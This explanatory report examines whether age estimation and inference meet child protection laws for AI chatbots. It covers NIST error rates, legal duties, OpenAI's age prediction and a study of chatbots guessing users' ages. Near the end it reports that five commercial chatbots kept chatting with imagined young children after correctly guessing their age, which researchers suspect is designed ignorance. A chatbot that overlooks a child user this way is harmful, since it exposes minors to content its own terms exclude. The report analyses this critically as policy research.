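# Whether age estimation satisfies child protection law for AI assistants

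## What counts as estimating, inferring or verifying age?

Age assurance is the general name for the ways a shop, venue or online service finds out a person's age or age group. A bartender who judges a customer's age by their face and then asks for a driving licence has used two of them. Online services do the same with software. Pornography sites and social media have faced age assurance requirements for some time, and laws in several countries now require the companies behind AI chatbots either to find out which users are minors or to treat every user as one. Many of these companies judge age from a user's face, account history or conversations with the chatbot. These methods produce a likely age and are sometimes wrong, and countries differ on whether that is good enough.

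Chatbots drew attention partly because so many children use them. In November 2026, the UK communications regulator Ofcom reported that young people lead the country's adoption of chatbots (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). It had surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, as Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives 64% for adults and adds that 35% of the child users talk to a chatbot daily, though it applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17. Much of this use is ordinary, with 53% of child users going to a chatbot for schoolwork. The 9% who went for company or someone to talk to, about one in fourteen of all the children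 online, drew more attention. The survey did not measure harm. Harm came to public attention through the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, that August.

### Definitions

The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), recognises three methods of age assurance: verification, estimation and inference. The result can be an exact age, a threshold such as "over 18", or a range such as 13 to 17.

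Age verification calculates a person's age from a confirmed date of birth, such as the one on a passport held up to a phone's camera. The service does not have to see the birth date, because a digital wallet on the phone can send it cryptographic proof only that the holder is over 18.

Age estimation analyses features of a person that change with age. For example, a machine-learning model can compare the face in a selfie with patterns it has learned from other faces and return a likely age. Other methods analyse a person's voice or the shape of their hand.

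Age inference draws a conclusion about age from a verified fact other than a birth date. The usual example is a credit card. If banks in a country issue cards only to adults, the rightful holder of a card is an adult. ISO/IEC also give the example of a marriage certificate, which shows that its holder is over 16 in a country where nobody younger may marry.

Unlike all of these methods, self-declaration only asks the user to type a birth date or tick a box, and nothing checks the answer. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at German institutions, mentions it only for completeness and leaves it out of the comparison because it involves no technical identification of minors. *Age Assurance Rules* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, lists it among the common signals of age. Both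 choices are reasonable. A stated birth date is information, and most people may well give the right one, but it doesn't stop a twelve-year-old who gives a false one.

New York's Attorney General set out the state's own definitions in the final rules for the SAFE for Kids Act, released on July 28, 2026 and taking effect in January 2027. The Act covers personalised social media feeds and night-time notifications. The rules do not concern chatbots as such, but they are unusually detailed, and other states may copy them. *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, describes estimation as the analysis of a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example from a selfie, a short video or an audio recording. Verification relies on generally accepted identification or an official source of records. Inference uses verified information other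 than a direct statement of age.

So far, New York's categories look like the international standard's in different wording, but the two treat behaviour differently. ISO/IEC classes the use of information about what a person does, such as social media data or email use, as estimation, even when the technique is as simple as a keyword search. On ZwillGen's reading of the Attorney General's materials, New York treats activity on the platform and information tied to a validated email address or phone number as examples of inference. Lueks and colleagues also class behavioural traces as inference and keep estimation for biometric features. They classify credit cards differently too, counting card details among the documents used for verification.

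This difference matters for a chatbot because behaviour is the evidence its provider has most of. Suppose software reads a user's messages, finds mentions of a maths test on Friday and a mother who takes the phone away at ten, and concludes that the user is about 14. This is estimation under the international standard but hard to classify under New York's scheme. The user's manner of writing might be a behavioural characteristic, which points to estimation, while the stored account record is platform activity, which points to inference. But inference has to start from verified information, and nobody has verified what the user wrote. It is simplest to follow New York for account history and for email and phone records, calling conclusions from those inference, and to keep estimation for conclusions drawn from a person's face, voice or manner.

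The label matters little in New York, where a platform may use any of the three methods, provided the method passes the required tests. It can matter more where a law specifically requires verification. According to Lueks and colleagues, German youth protection law allows hardcore pornography only inside closed user groups, which in practice means using approved verification systems that identify the person and authenticate them again at each visit.

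### From a probability to a yes or no

Software that estimates age from a selfie may return "19" when the likely range is perhaps 15 to 23. Inference is also uncertain, even when no software is involved. A credit card makes it very probable that the user is an adult, though a parent may have lent it. An email address that has been in use for ten years makes it fairly probable. A service has to let the user in or not, so somebody has to choose a probability threshold, and that choice greatly affects who gets in.

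Suppose a system's age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of four years. The service can require an estimate of at least 18, or it can add a margin above the legal age, called a buffer, and require an estimate of at least 25.

| True age | Share who pass at 18 | Share who pass at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 11% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 89% |

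The buffer stops nearly all the minors, but also nine out of ten 20-year-olds. No threshold avoids this tradeoff, because a system that is typically off by a few years gives similar estimates for 17-year-olds and 20-year-olds. Only a more accurate method, or a second one, can stop more minors and fewer 20-year-olds at the same time.

For this reason many systems allow a third answer, "undecided", and send the user on to another check. ISO/IEC call this successive validation and give the example of verifying a user's age when an estimate is inconclusive. A system that leaves many users undecided can look more accurate than it is in daily use, because the hard cases are not counted. New York's tests therefore measure the rate of inconclusive results as well as errors, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*.

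### Two kinds of error

A false acceptance is a minor wrongly classed as an adult, and a false rejection is an adult wrongly classed as a minor. Winecoff and Cooper prefer these to the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative" because readers cannot easily tell whether a positive result means the user is let in or kept out.

In New York, a false positive is a minor whom the system takes for an adult. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* reports that the limits on false positives range from 0.1% for the youngest children to 15% for 17-year-olds. A chatbot provider whose software searches for minors would naturally use the term for the opposite error, an adult mistaken for a minor. The international standard's definition fits either usage because it does not specify which result is the positive one, so two companies could both report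 a false positive rate of 5% and be describing opposite errors.

The false acceptance rate is the share of minors whom a check passes as adults, and the false rejection rate is the share of adults whom it turns away. Neither rate measures what share of the people classed as minors are actually adults. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 10,000 of them minors, and its check has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10%. The check passes 500 minors as adults and correctly classes 9,500 as minors, but it also classes 9,000 adults as minors, so almost half of the protected group are adults. This happens whenever adults far outnumber minors, and it explains why a provider may hesitate to set a strict threshold even when it takes child safety seriously.

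Lawmakers have paid more attention to false acceptances than to false rejections. Winecoff and Cooper argue that accuracy thresholds and penalties should apply to both errors, so that a provider cannot comply by turning away large numbers of adults. They also want anyone wrongly refused to have a prompt appeal that does not require substantially more personal data. This is hard to achieve, since the obvious way to appeal a wrong selfie estimate is to show an identity document. Under New York's approach, Inside Privacy notes, at least one method for the check and one for the appeal must work without government identification.

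### How verification fails

Documents avoid the threshold problem, and Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance from verification as high and from estimation as low to medium. But before a document can count as proof of a user's age, ISO/IEC require a check that it is genuine, belongs to the right person, and has not expired or been revoked or suspended. They warn of fake driving licences, doctored passports and falsified database records.

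A borrowed document is harder to catch than a forged one because it is genuine and valid but belongs to someone else, such as an older brother. Services therefore often ask for a selfie or a short video with the document. Comparing the two faces gives a probability that is judged against a threshold, so some uncertainty remains.

It is hard to say how often this happens. The surveys that Lueks and colleagues collected record people's doubts about age checks rather than a measured rate of false acceptance. In one, about a quarter of respondents lacked confidence that age checks on pornography sites would work in practice, and some mentioned teenagers who would use a parent's credentials.

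Verification can also fail people who tell the truth, because some adults have no suitable document and young people often have none either. Germany, for example, requires an identity document only from the age of 16. Verification is therefore much better at showing that someone is 30 than that someone is 14, which is a drawback for any service that wants to treat 14-year-olds and 17-year-olds differently.

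### Three legal duties

How much an error matters depends on what the law requires the provider to do with the result. Some laws require providers to keep minors out. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service that carries pornography must ensure that under-18s are "not normally able to encounter" it. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, in force since December 2025, works similarly. Under these laws, a false acceptance gives a child the access the law forbids, and a false rejection shuts an adult out.

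Other laws require providers to treat known minors differently. The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits advertising based on profiling where a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. As Lueks and colleagues point out, the Act does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out. Such a duty leaves a gap, because a company that never checks may never know. An age estimate can also create the duty it was supposed to help with, since a provider whose own software has put a user at 15 may have trouble maintaining that it did not know the user was a minor.

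The remaining duty is to protect everyone unless a user is shown to be an adult. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, which governs children's personal data, gives services that children are likely to use a choice between treating all users as children and finding a reliable way to tell children from adults. New York's law takes the same approach. A platform may not show its personalised feed to a user until it establishes that the user is an adult or a parent has agreed, and it may not respond by removing minors from the service. Minors keep access to everything except that feed, ZwillGen explains.

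Legal duties differ most clearly in how they treat a user whose age the provider cannot determine. If the law requires the provider to keep minors out, the provider must refuse this user. If the law protects only known minors, the user gets the adult service, and if protection is the default, the user gets the minor's version. Under default protection, an adult mistaken for a minor loses some features, which is usually a smaller loss than the whole service, so a strict threshold is easier to defend.

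Winecoff and Cooper add that an age check protects nobody by itself, because it only determines which rules apply. The law must also specify those rules, which for a chatbot might include switching off long-term memory for minors. This matters more for general assistants than for pornography sites, which can simply turn minors away. A 15-year-old may use the same assistant for help with chemistry and for company at night, and a rule that bars minors takes away both.

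## How often do age checks get it wrong?

Error rates depend mostly on how close the user is to the legal age and how large a buffer the service adds. The evidence is best for facial age estimation, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an open evaluation where any developer can submit an algorithm for free. Much less is known about checks that rely on email addresses, phone contracts or bank accounts.

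### From a selfie to an age

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, software finds the face in the picture. A liveness check then tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, not a printed photograph or a replayed video. Next, a neural network trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age, for example as 23.4. Finally, the service compares the estimate with its threshold and usually sends anyone below it to a stronger check. The software does not need to know who the person is, and the service can delete the picture as soon as it has the estimate.

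The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between estimated and true age. If the software estimates that three 17-year-olds are 15, 18 and 21, its errors are two, one and four years, and the mean is 2.3. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's regularly updated report, found that the best mean error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later. They warn that this average is a poor guide for age limits because it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. With a threshold of 18, software that always guessed three years too low would stop every 17-year-old, while software that always guessed three years too high would let in every 15-year-old, even though both have a mean error of three years.

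Lighting, head angle, glasses and facial expression all affect the estimate. In a one-minute phone video of a NIST researcher, the estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. Some of the error is also specific to the person. NIST tested 33 algorithms on about 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 in almost the same pose. The algorithms' average errors ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years, and the six from the first round of testing nearly always overestimated his age. The reason is unknown. A second selfie may therefore not correct a wrong result, so a 20-year-old whose age is estimated as 17 needs a different kind of check.

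### Why most mistakes happen near 18

Mistakes cluster around the legal age because a smaller error is enough there to put someone on the wrong side. A 17-year-old passes a threshold of 25 only if the software overestimates their age by at least eight years, while a 14-year-old passes only if it overestimates by at least eleven. The software is not especially bad at judging teenagers. In visa photographs from Mexico, Hanaoka and colleagues found smaller errors for children than for adults.

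NIST's figures for each year of age show how quickly the risk rises. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms and about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The rates below come from the immigration office photographs, in which people face the camera without glasses against a plain background. They are averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth, and they assume a threshold of 25, the usual choice for an age limit of 18.

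| Share estimated at 25 or older, by true age | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (lowest rate at 17) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Ondato (median rate at 17) | 1.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 16.9% | 24.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (highest rate at 17) | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 66.3% | 71.7% |

*For Idemia and Ondato, the rows show the newer of two versions.*

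Passing someone aged 17 or under is a false acceptance. The software is right to pass people aged 18 or over, but it passes few of them. Idemia's algorithm was the best at stopping 17-year-olds, passing 1.9% of them, but it also passed only 3.0% of 18-year-olds, so it barely told the two groups apart.

The lowest error rate has fallen since testing began. In the first results, published in May 2024, false acceptance rates at a threshold of 25 ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on immigration office photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By May 2026, the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, achieved by the German company Dermalog, as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports. If that rate is for 17-year-olds, as the earlier ones were, it compares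 with 15.2% for Dermalog's previous version. The lowest rate has hardly changed since August 2025, when it was 1.9%, a difference well within the margin. NIST updated its results again in late July. In September, Singal (2026) found in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings still depend on which ages matter most, demographics, image resolution and the threshold.

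A real service may have higher error rates than these. The algorithms are prototypes and may differ from the products that companies sell, and few selfies are as carefully taken as an immigration office portrait. In the first round, the lowest false acceptance rate was 13.0% on the border photographs, which officers take quickly with a cheap webcam. That was almost three times the lowest rate on the office portraits.

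A legal limit of 16, such as Australia's for social media, is harder to check. Rijo notes that Ofcom considers current methods reasonably good at separating adults from under-18s, but that far fewer can separate a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that the best mean error for ages 13 to 16, which Yoti achieved in a 2025 update, was about two years, as large as the gap between 14 and 16.

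### What a buffer costs

NIST's results show the tradeoff between accepting minors and rejecting adults. When NIST raised the age threshold from 25 to 28, the share of 17-year-olds who passed Ondato's check fell from 7.8% to 1.8%, but the share of adults it rejected rose from 10.3% to 17.7%.

NIST calculates false rejection over adults aged 18 to 71, weighting each year of age equally. Seven of those 54 years are below 25, so even a perfect estimator would turn back 13% of adults at a threshold of 25. Idemia's algorithm turned back 14.0%, so nearly all of its false rejections come from the buffer, not from errors. An algorithm can get below 13%, as Hangzhuo AIlu's did with 4.8%, only by overestimating the ages of some young adults, and algorithms that do this tend to let in more minors too.

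For a chatbot, 13% is probably too low. If a third of a service's adult users are aged 18 to 24, even a perfect age estimator with a threshold of 25 would send that third to another check.

NIST also publishes a combined false acceptance rate for each algorithm, which it calls "ineffectiveness". The rate is meant to give most weight to older teenagers, because NIST assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would try to get past a check. However, the formula in NIST's report gives most weight to the youngest, and the published figures match the formula. Rijo quotes a combined rate of 2.9% for one algorithm at a threshold of 25, but it would be about 9% with the weights NIST describes. The rates for each year of age are safer to use.

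### Does false acceptance exceed 40% at 17?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, made this claim in a letter to California's Attorney General about the state's planned age assurance rules. EFF cited NIST's evaluation but did not name an algorithm or a threshold.

In the August 2025 edition, at a threshold of 25, the claim fits only one of 33 algorithms, Hangzhuo AIlu's from China, which let through 52.2%. The next highest rate was 37.3%, the median was 7.8%, and 30 of the 33 let through 20% or fewer. At a threshold of 28, Hangzhuo AIlu's rate drops to 26.3%. So the claim is wrong as a general description of facial age estimation for services that use the usual buffer.

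The claim is more plausible for a service with no buffer. In the earlier bell-curve example, 40% of 17-year-olds passed a threshold of 18. EFF also argues that software that can only place someone between 15 and 19 cannot enforce a limit of 18. That is true without a buffer, but a buffer shifts most of the errors from minors to young adults. Those adults then need another way to prove their age. EFF's letter has better evidence on this point, citing estimates that about 15 million adult US citizens have no driving licence and 2.6 million have no government photo ID.

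### Sex, ethnicity and skin tone

Average error rates don't show the large differences between groups. Of the 33 algorithms, 30 passed girls aged 14 to 17 as adults more often than boys of the same age when the threshold was 25. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British company, let through 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls. A chatbot that relied on it would mistake seven times as many girls as boys for adults, if equal numbers used the service.

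Differences by region of birth can be even larger. With the older of two algorithms from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology, 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa passed as 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Newer algorithms do better, but their error rates still vary between groups. One from Innovatrics let through 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average but 17% of girls born in East Africa, with a margin of error of four points. The NYC Health Department pointed out in its comments on New York's proposed rules that a method could stay under an overall limit and still exceed it for one sex or ethnic group.

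NIST's figures do not support EFF's broader claim that the tools "consistently fail" for Black and Asian people. With Regula's algorithm, 3% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa passed, compared with 0.2% of those born in East Asia. The gaps are real but vary greatly between algorithms, and Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that they were narrowing among the newest ones. EFF's claim that age estimation works worse for transgender people rests on a 2019 study of software that classifies gender rather than estimating age.

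NIST has no figures for skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to derive it from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because software may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones or jaw shape. They use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of the countries in NIST's six regions is in the Americas, Western Europe or Oceania (NIST, 2026). The rates by region are therefore weak evidence of how well the software estimates the ages of groups such as Black teenagers born in the United States.

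Indigenous Australians are also missing from NIST's regions, but Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial included them. The government published the trial's report in August 2025, a few months before its minimum age for social media took effect. Nick Evershed and Josh Nicholas of the Guardian analysed the data the following month. According to EFF, which mistakenly connects the trial with a British ban, they found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or South-East Asian backgrounds. It tended to place Indigenous people above the age limit and South-East Asian people below it, and it took longer to give both groups a result. If so, Indigenous children were more likely to miss out on protection, and South-East Asian users were more likely to lose access they were entitled to. EFF gives no error rates, so the size of these differences is unclear from its account.

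Some people get no estimate at all. Most of the algorithms in NIST's tests processed nearly every photograph, but one from Jumio failed to process 4.3% of the border pictures of 18- to 24-year-olds. EFF says some software does not detect the faces of people with facial differences, who number about 100 million worldwide. When the software gives no estimate, access depends entirely on the alternative that the service offers.

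### Email, phone and bank checks

Other checks rely on records. A mobile network can confirm that an adult holds a phone contract, and a bank can confirm, with the customer's consent, that the account holder is over 18. Software can also infer age from how long an email address has been in use. These checks don't depend on how old someone looks, so they should not share the errors of facial estimation. This makes them useful as a second step for adults wrongly rejected by a selfie check.

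The accuracy of record-based checks is much harder to judge, because NIST's evaluation covers only faces and there is no comparable public test for records. The minors they wrongly accept will probably be mostly those using an adult's account, as with a borrowed credit card, and the adults they wrongly reject will probably be mostly those who lack the record. EFF reports that 18% of US households had no credit card in 2022. Immigrants may find it hard to get one whatever their legal status. An 18-year-old who has just opened a first bank account may be able to prove their age with it but not with a new email address.

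There are also no reliable figures for how often minors deliberately get past age checks. NIST does not test attempts to deceive age estimation software with disguises, cosmetics or other means, and it evaluates software for detecting fake faces separately. It assumed that 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get past a check, but did not measure this. Hanaoka and colleagues call their model "ad hoc" and invite analysts to replace it. The false acceptance rates above are for people who are not trying to fool the software, so a live service should expect more minors to get through.

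### A million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and an age check with 10% false acceptance and 5% false rejection. The check passes 10,000 minors as adults and classifies 45,000 adults as minors. Those adults make up a third of the 135,000 users classified as minors.

The provider could choose a stricter threshold, with 2% false acceptance and 14% false rejection. These rates are close to those of Idemia's algorithm at a threshold of 25, if 17-year-olds stand in for all minors. The provider could also offer a second check to everyone the software rejects. Suppose this check clears 80% of the adults and none of the minors.

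| Check | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of the minor group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false acceptance, 5% false rejection | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 2% false acceptance, 14% false rejection | 2,000 | 126,000 | 56% |
| The stricter check, then a second one | 2,000 | 25,200 | 20% |

The stricter threshold alone cuts the number of unprotected minors by four fifths but nearly triples the number of adults with restricted accounts. Adding the second check brings both numbers below their levels under the looser threshold. However, the provider then asks 224,000 people for more evidence, including 98,000 minors who cannot honestly provide it.

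If fewer than about 64% of the adults sent to the second check complete it, more adults end up with a minor's account than under the looser threshold. Some will have no suitable document, and others will not want to show one to a chatbot company. Many may not bother if the minor's version still does what they need.

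## Can an AI assistant work out a user's age from their account and conversations?

Chatbot companies can estimate a user's age without asking for a selfie or a document. They know when the user opened the account, what hours the user is active and what the user writes about. These records look different for a 14-year-old doing homework and an accountant. Some companies now run software that uses this information to sort users into age groups. They publish little about how often it is wrong, so most of what outsiders know comes from one leaked figure and two sets of tests.

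### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began using what it calls age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. The help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. A machine-learning model combines these signals to estimate whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18. Neither document gives the weight of each signal, the threshold or an error rate.

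OpenAI treats the stated age as only one signal and repeats its prediction over time, so it may move an account registered with an adult's birth date into the minors' version after months of adult use. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can go on using the account. In January the company promised to "default to a safer experience" when it was not confident or lacked information. The messaging service Discord, which runs a similar model, instead assigns an age group only when the model's confidence is high and sends everyone else to an ordinary age check.

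Adults in the wrong version can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users whose version changes after an updated prediction can appeal at any time, but OpenAI does not offer verification on every account.

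OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age. This is convenient for adults, but a minor who gets past the selfie check is not caught later. Suppose the prediction misses 12% of minors and the selfie check wrongly passes 8% of the minors who try it, about the median rate for 17-year-olds in NIST's tests. Then 19% of all minors would end up with adult accounts if every minor the prediction caught tried a selfie, and 14% would if a quarter of them did.

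### What a minor's account changes

Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its model estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The launch covered free and paid personal plans worldwide, with Australia due to follow in September (MacRumors, *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*, 2026). ChatGPT for Teens adds settings and filters to the ordinary product that restrict graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also instructs ChatGPT not to use romantic language with minors or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers get a tutoring mode and break reminders, and see no advertisements. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when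 ChatGPT is off and may receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

These settings determine how much harm is done when a teenager is taken for an adult. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch for its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). On accounts registered to teenagers, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in both periods. On 201 prompts that psychiatrists had marked in advance as needing a referral to help, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share that pointed to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may also have changed between the two periods, so the new settings may not explain the difference. The testers found no difference between accounts registered at 13 and at 17. A teenager whom OpenAI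 takes for an adult therefore loses firm protection against sexual roleplay, but it is less clear how much protection they lose in a crisis.

### How often OpenAI's model is wrong

The only known error rate comes from a leak. OpenAI's system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The report was about a planned "Adult Mode" with erotic text chats, which OpenAI postponed indefinitely in early March 2026. With about 100 million underage users a week, 12% would be 12 million minors. The rate may have improved since, and it is unclear whether it includes teenagers who gave their real birth date, who are easy to classify.

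Nothing comparable exists for false rejection. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who had been placed in the teenagers' version and didn't want to hand over personal data to get out, but complaints don't show how often this happens. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if 100 million are minors, each percentage point of false rejection would put about nine million adults in the wrong version.

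Common Sense Media also tested what happens when a child lies about their age at sign-up. Its testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about locker combinations, starting puberty, summer camps and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took this into account, and one correctly stated the user's age, but OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teenagers' version and never asked the testers to verify their age.

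If the model missed 12% of all minors regardless of circumstances, it would miss all three accounts only about twice in a thousand tests. So it probably misses a much larger share of minors on new accounts with a false adult birth date. This is to be expected because a week is too short for patterns of use to show, the testers were adults imitating children, and at least one account had a paid subscription, which may suggest an adult. But OpenAI had promised the safer version when information was incomplete, and a new account with a week of mixed evidence is a fair example of that. Either the stated age of 19 outweighed everything else, or the default does not work as OpenAI described it.

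Geoffrey Fowler of Common Sense Media argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before it lets anyone in. Identifying them faster is the harder option, since a model that relies on account history needs some history first.

### Character.AI and Anthropic

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, has barred under-18s from open-ended chat with them since November 25, 2025. The company announced the ban four weeks earlier, along with a new age assurance system and an interim limit of two hours a day (Fortune, 2025). Minors can still make videos and stories with the characters and read their old chats. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, still describes a two-hour daily limit on the teenagers' version.

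In the weeks before the ban, Character.AI judged age from the type of character a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This is weak evidence on its own, because plenty of adults like cartoon characters. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the fuller system also uses login information, activity on the platform and third-party data, which the company expected to be enough in most cases. Users whose age is still unclear go to Persona for a selfie check and, if that fails, an identity document check. A second PiunikaWeb (2025) report noted that the check ran only in the United States in late November 2025. Elsewhere, the ban presumably depended mostly on the age users had given. Character.AI does not appear to have published an error rate.

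Anthropic takes a third approach with its assistant Claude, which it offers only to adults. In a December 2025 statement on user wellbeing, the company said that new users must affirm that they are 18 or over. If someone later mentions being younger, software flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. The company was also developing software to detect subtler signs of age in conversations. The statement included no error rates.

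The three companies need different levels of certainty because mistaking an adult for a minor has different consequences at each. The adult loses access to some content at OpenAI and to the main feature at Character.AI, and would lose the account at Anthropic. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to review an account before disabling it, but the review also means that a minor who never mentions their age may stay for a long time.

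### Can the chatbots themselves tell?

Another method is to ask the chatbot how old its user seems. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, 2026) did this with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They ran 1,050 experiments in December 2025 and January 2026 without logging in, so each chat started with no account and no history.

The researchers wrote prompts for children of 5, 7, 9 and 11. For each age, five explicit prompts gave an age, birthday or school grade, and six implicit prompts hinted at the child's age through arithmetic from the right school year or a television programme rated for that age. The spelling matched the age, so a prompt for age five had "pepa pig" for Peppa Pig. They also wrote ten implicit prompts each for teenagers and adults, on subjects such as exam preparation and salary negotiations.

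In the short experiments, the software sent one prompt, asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, and then asked for a poem about dogs to see whether the chat was still open. In the long ones, it sent all six hints and then the five explicit prompts, asking for a guess after each. The team repeated each experiment three times. Two researchers labelled a third of the results by hand, and Gemini labelled the rest. Where both kinds of label existed, they matched 94% of the time.

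The table gives the share of answers that correctly placed the child under 13.

| Age of the imagined child | After one hint | After six hints | After one explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |
| All four | 19% | 42% | 93% |

*Each figure for a single age after six hints comes from only 15 chats.*

In the long chats, the figure for explicit statements rose to 99%. The improvement from 19% to 42% depends almost entirely on younger children, as the chatbots recognised an 11-year-old from hints in only one of 15 long chats. They did better with older users, placing teenagers between 13 and 17 in 78% of the short experiments and 87% of the guesses in the long ones. For adults, they guessed 18 or over in 79% and 99% respectively.

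These figures don't measure how well a chatbot separates minors from adults. An estimate of 14 for an 11-year-old counts as wrong, although it correctly places the child under a legal limit of 18. Missing answers count as wrong too. For children's hints, the chatbots readily gave an age only about half the time, and Gemini sometimes replied that it had no way to work one out. The 19% therefore reflects missing answers as well as wrong estimates.

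None of the five chatbots stopped the chat in any of the 720 experiments that imitated a child, even after guessing the child's age correctly. In two experiments, the reply suggested involving an adult but didn't mention consent or the child's use of the chatbot. At the time, all five companies' terms excluded children under 13, except that Google allowed them on parent-supervised accounts.

Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance", meaning that the companies designed the chatbots to avoid recognising children. They note that Meta AI used emojis and slang with the five-year-old from the start but estimated that the user was over 20 until the user stated their age. ChatGPT once worked out from a 2020 birth date that the user was five, then insisted that the user was 16. Neither example proves intent. Language models tend to copy the style of the text they receive, so a chatbot can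 reply childishly to a childish message without judging the user's age, and ChatGPT's answer of 16 looks more like an arithmetic error. A company might also train a chatbot not to guess personal characteristics to protect privacy.

The study's prototype is better evidence that companies could do more. It was a Gemini model with written instructions to keep a running estimate of the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of 60 short chats with an explicit statement, but only six of 72 with a single hint, all six with the imaginary five-year-old. In the long chats it ended every child's chat before the fourth guess, when it still had only hints to go on, whereas the commercial chatbots had nearly always failed to recognise the 11-year-old after six. A few paragraphs of instructions made most of the difference, though a system tuned to stop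 chats this early would need testing on many more adults than the study had.

### Laboratory prompts and real use

The prompts contain clearer clues to age than real conversations do. Figueira and colleagues wrote them by hand because they knew of no dataset of children's chats with chatbots, and collecting one would raise ethical problems. Real children use autocorrect or dictate their messages, which removes the spelling mistakes that helped to identify the five-year-old. Adults also send prompts that could look like a child's, as when parents ask about Peppa Pig or teachers ask for short facts about cells, and families share accounts. The test chats also ask the chatbot eleven times how old the user seems, which few children do.

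The clues are least useful around 18. The teenage prompts included Advanced Placement exams and university applications, but many American students are 18 when they sit those exams. A 17-year-old may also ask for a quick dinner recipe, as an adult might. A system that learned to recognise school pupils would class many 18-year-olds as minors and miss 17-year-olds who have left school. Facial estimation also has difficulty around 18, for a different reason.

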